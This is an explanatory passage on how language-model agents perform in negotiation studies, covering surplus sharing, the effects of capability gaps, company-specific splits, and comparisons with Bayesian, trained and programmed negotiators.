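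Similar outcomes can also come from quite different behaviour. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people, several language models and specially built Bayesian agents traded coloured chips in groups. Groups of people and groups of language models earned about the same total surplus. But the models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted, while people proposed trades that fitted norms of fairness and were refused more often. The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals that others often rejected, yet they earned the most. A language model's generous proposals might earn it much less against a Bayesian agent than against another language model.

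### When one agent is stronger

If one party switches to a stronger agent, the joint gain may grow, that party's share may grow, or both. Suppose two weak agents in example 1 split every issue evenly, for utilities of (3, 3). The table shows two possible results after A gets a stronger agent:

| Deal | Sum of utilities | A's share of the sum | Product ratio | B's gain as a fraction of its Nash gain |
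|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), two weak agents | 6 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| (5, 3), stronger agent for A | 8 | 63% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| (5.5, 1.5), stronger agent for A | 7 | 79% | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Both upgrades raise the sum of utilities and A's share of it. At (5, 3), A takes the whole improvement and B loses nothing, but at (5.5, 1.5), B loses half of what it had. Only B's own utility shows whether an upgrade harmed B. In the second deal, the sum still rises and the product ratio barely changes, from 0.56 to 0.52. Distance to the Nash point is no better a guide, since (3, 3) and (5, 3) are equally far from it.

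Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that more capable agents wasted less and also took more surplus from weaker opponents. The shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of current models. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee an outcome at least as good for everyone, so deals like (5.5, 1.5) are a real possibility.

The effect depended on the game. The conference abstract describes treaty bargaining as the game in which capability gaps mattered least, but the thesis lists it with item allocation as a game with especially strong signs of exploitation. The treaty results therefore warrant caution. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* also reports that more capability did not always help when competition was intense, and that giving models more time to reason did not reliably improve their results.

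Liang and Xu reached a more qualified conclusion. The most capable models in their study achieved 98.9% of the possible surplus before delay costs and never accepted loss-making contracts. The least capable achieved 91.0% and accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations. But the company that made a model predicted who got the surplus better than the model's capability did.

When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. Two copies of a model are equally capable, so a difference in ability can't explain Qwen's 70/30 split. An evaluator who treats every uneven split as exploitation would misjudge this case.

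Comparing a mixed pair with two copies of the same model avoids the mistake. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus from a GPT-5.2 seller, and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% from the same seller. GPT-5-mini's share is 14.8 points below an even split, but only 2.7 of those points come from using the weaker buyer. Evaluators also need to test each model as both buyer and seller. Against other companies' best models, Gemini kept 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen's best model kept only 27% as a seller.

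Liang and Xu also describe Project Deal, a trial in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of Anthropic employees. The more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. This fits Liang and Xu's finding that the stronger model within a family gets more, but because all the agents were Claude models, it does not show that the same would happen between models from different companies.

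General capability is also an imperfect measure of bargaining strength. Zhang, Chen and colleagues rank models by their LMArena ratings, which come from people's votes on chatbot answers. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to bargain from economic rewards and captured more than twice the surplus of much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with extensive reasoning. People who face such an agent could be at a disadvantage even if their own model is better at nearly everything else.

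Programmed negotiators can also outperform language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) tested nine open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in a simulated freight market. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programmed or trained agents, the language models lost 32 and won none. The models were small by current standards, and some of the failures had little to do with bargaining. One version of DeepSeek R1 found a partner only 2.5% of the time because its answers ran past a 90-second limit on the researchers' computer.

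That study ranks agents by profit, and a Nash benchmark would be hard to define there. Each shipper negotiates with several carriers at once, and after the talks a matching procedure can drop an agreed deal in favour of a better one. If one negotiation fails, the shipper's payoff depends on its other negotiations, which are still going on. Each pair's disagreement point therefore changes during the talks, and so does its Nash point.
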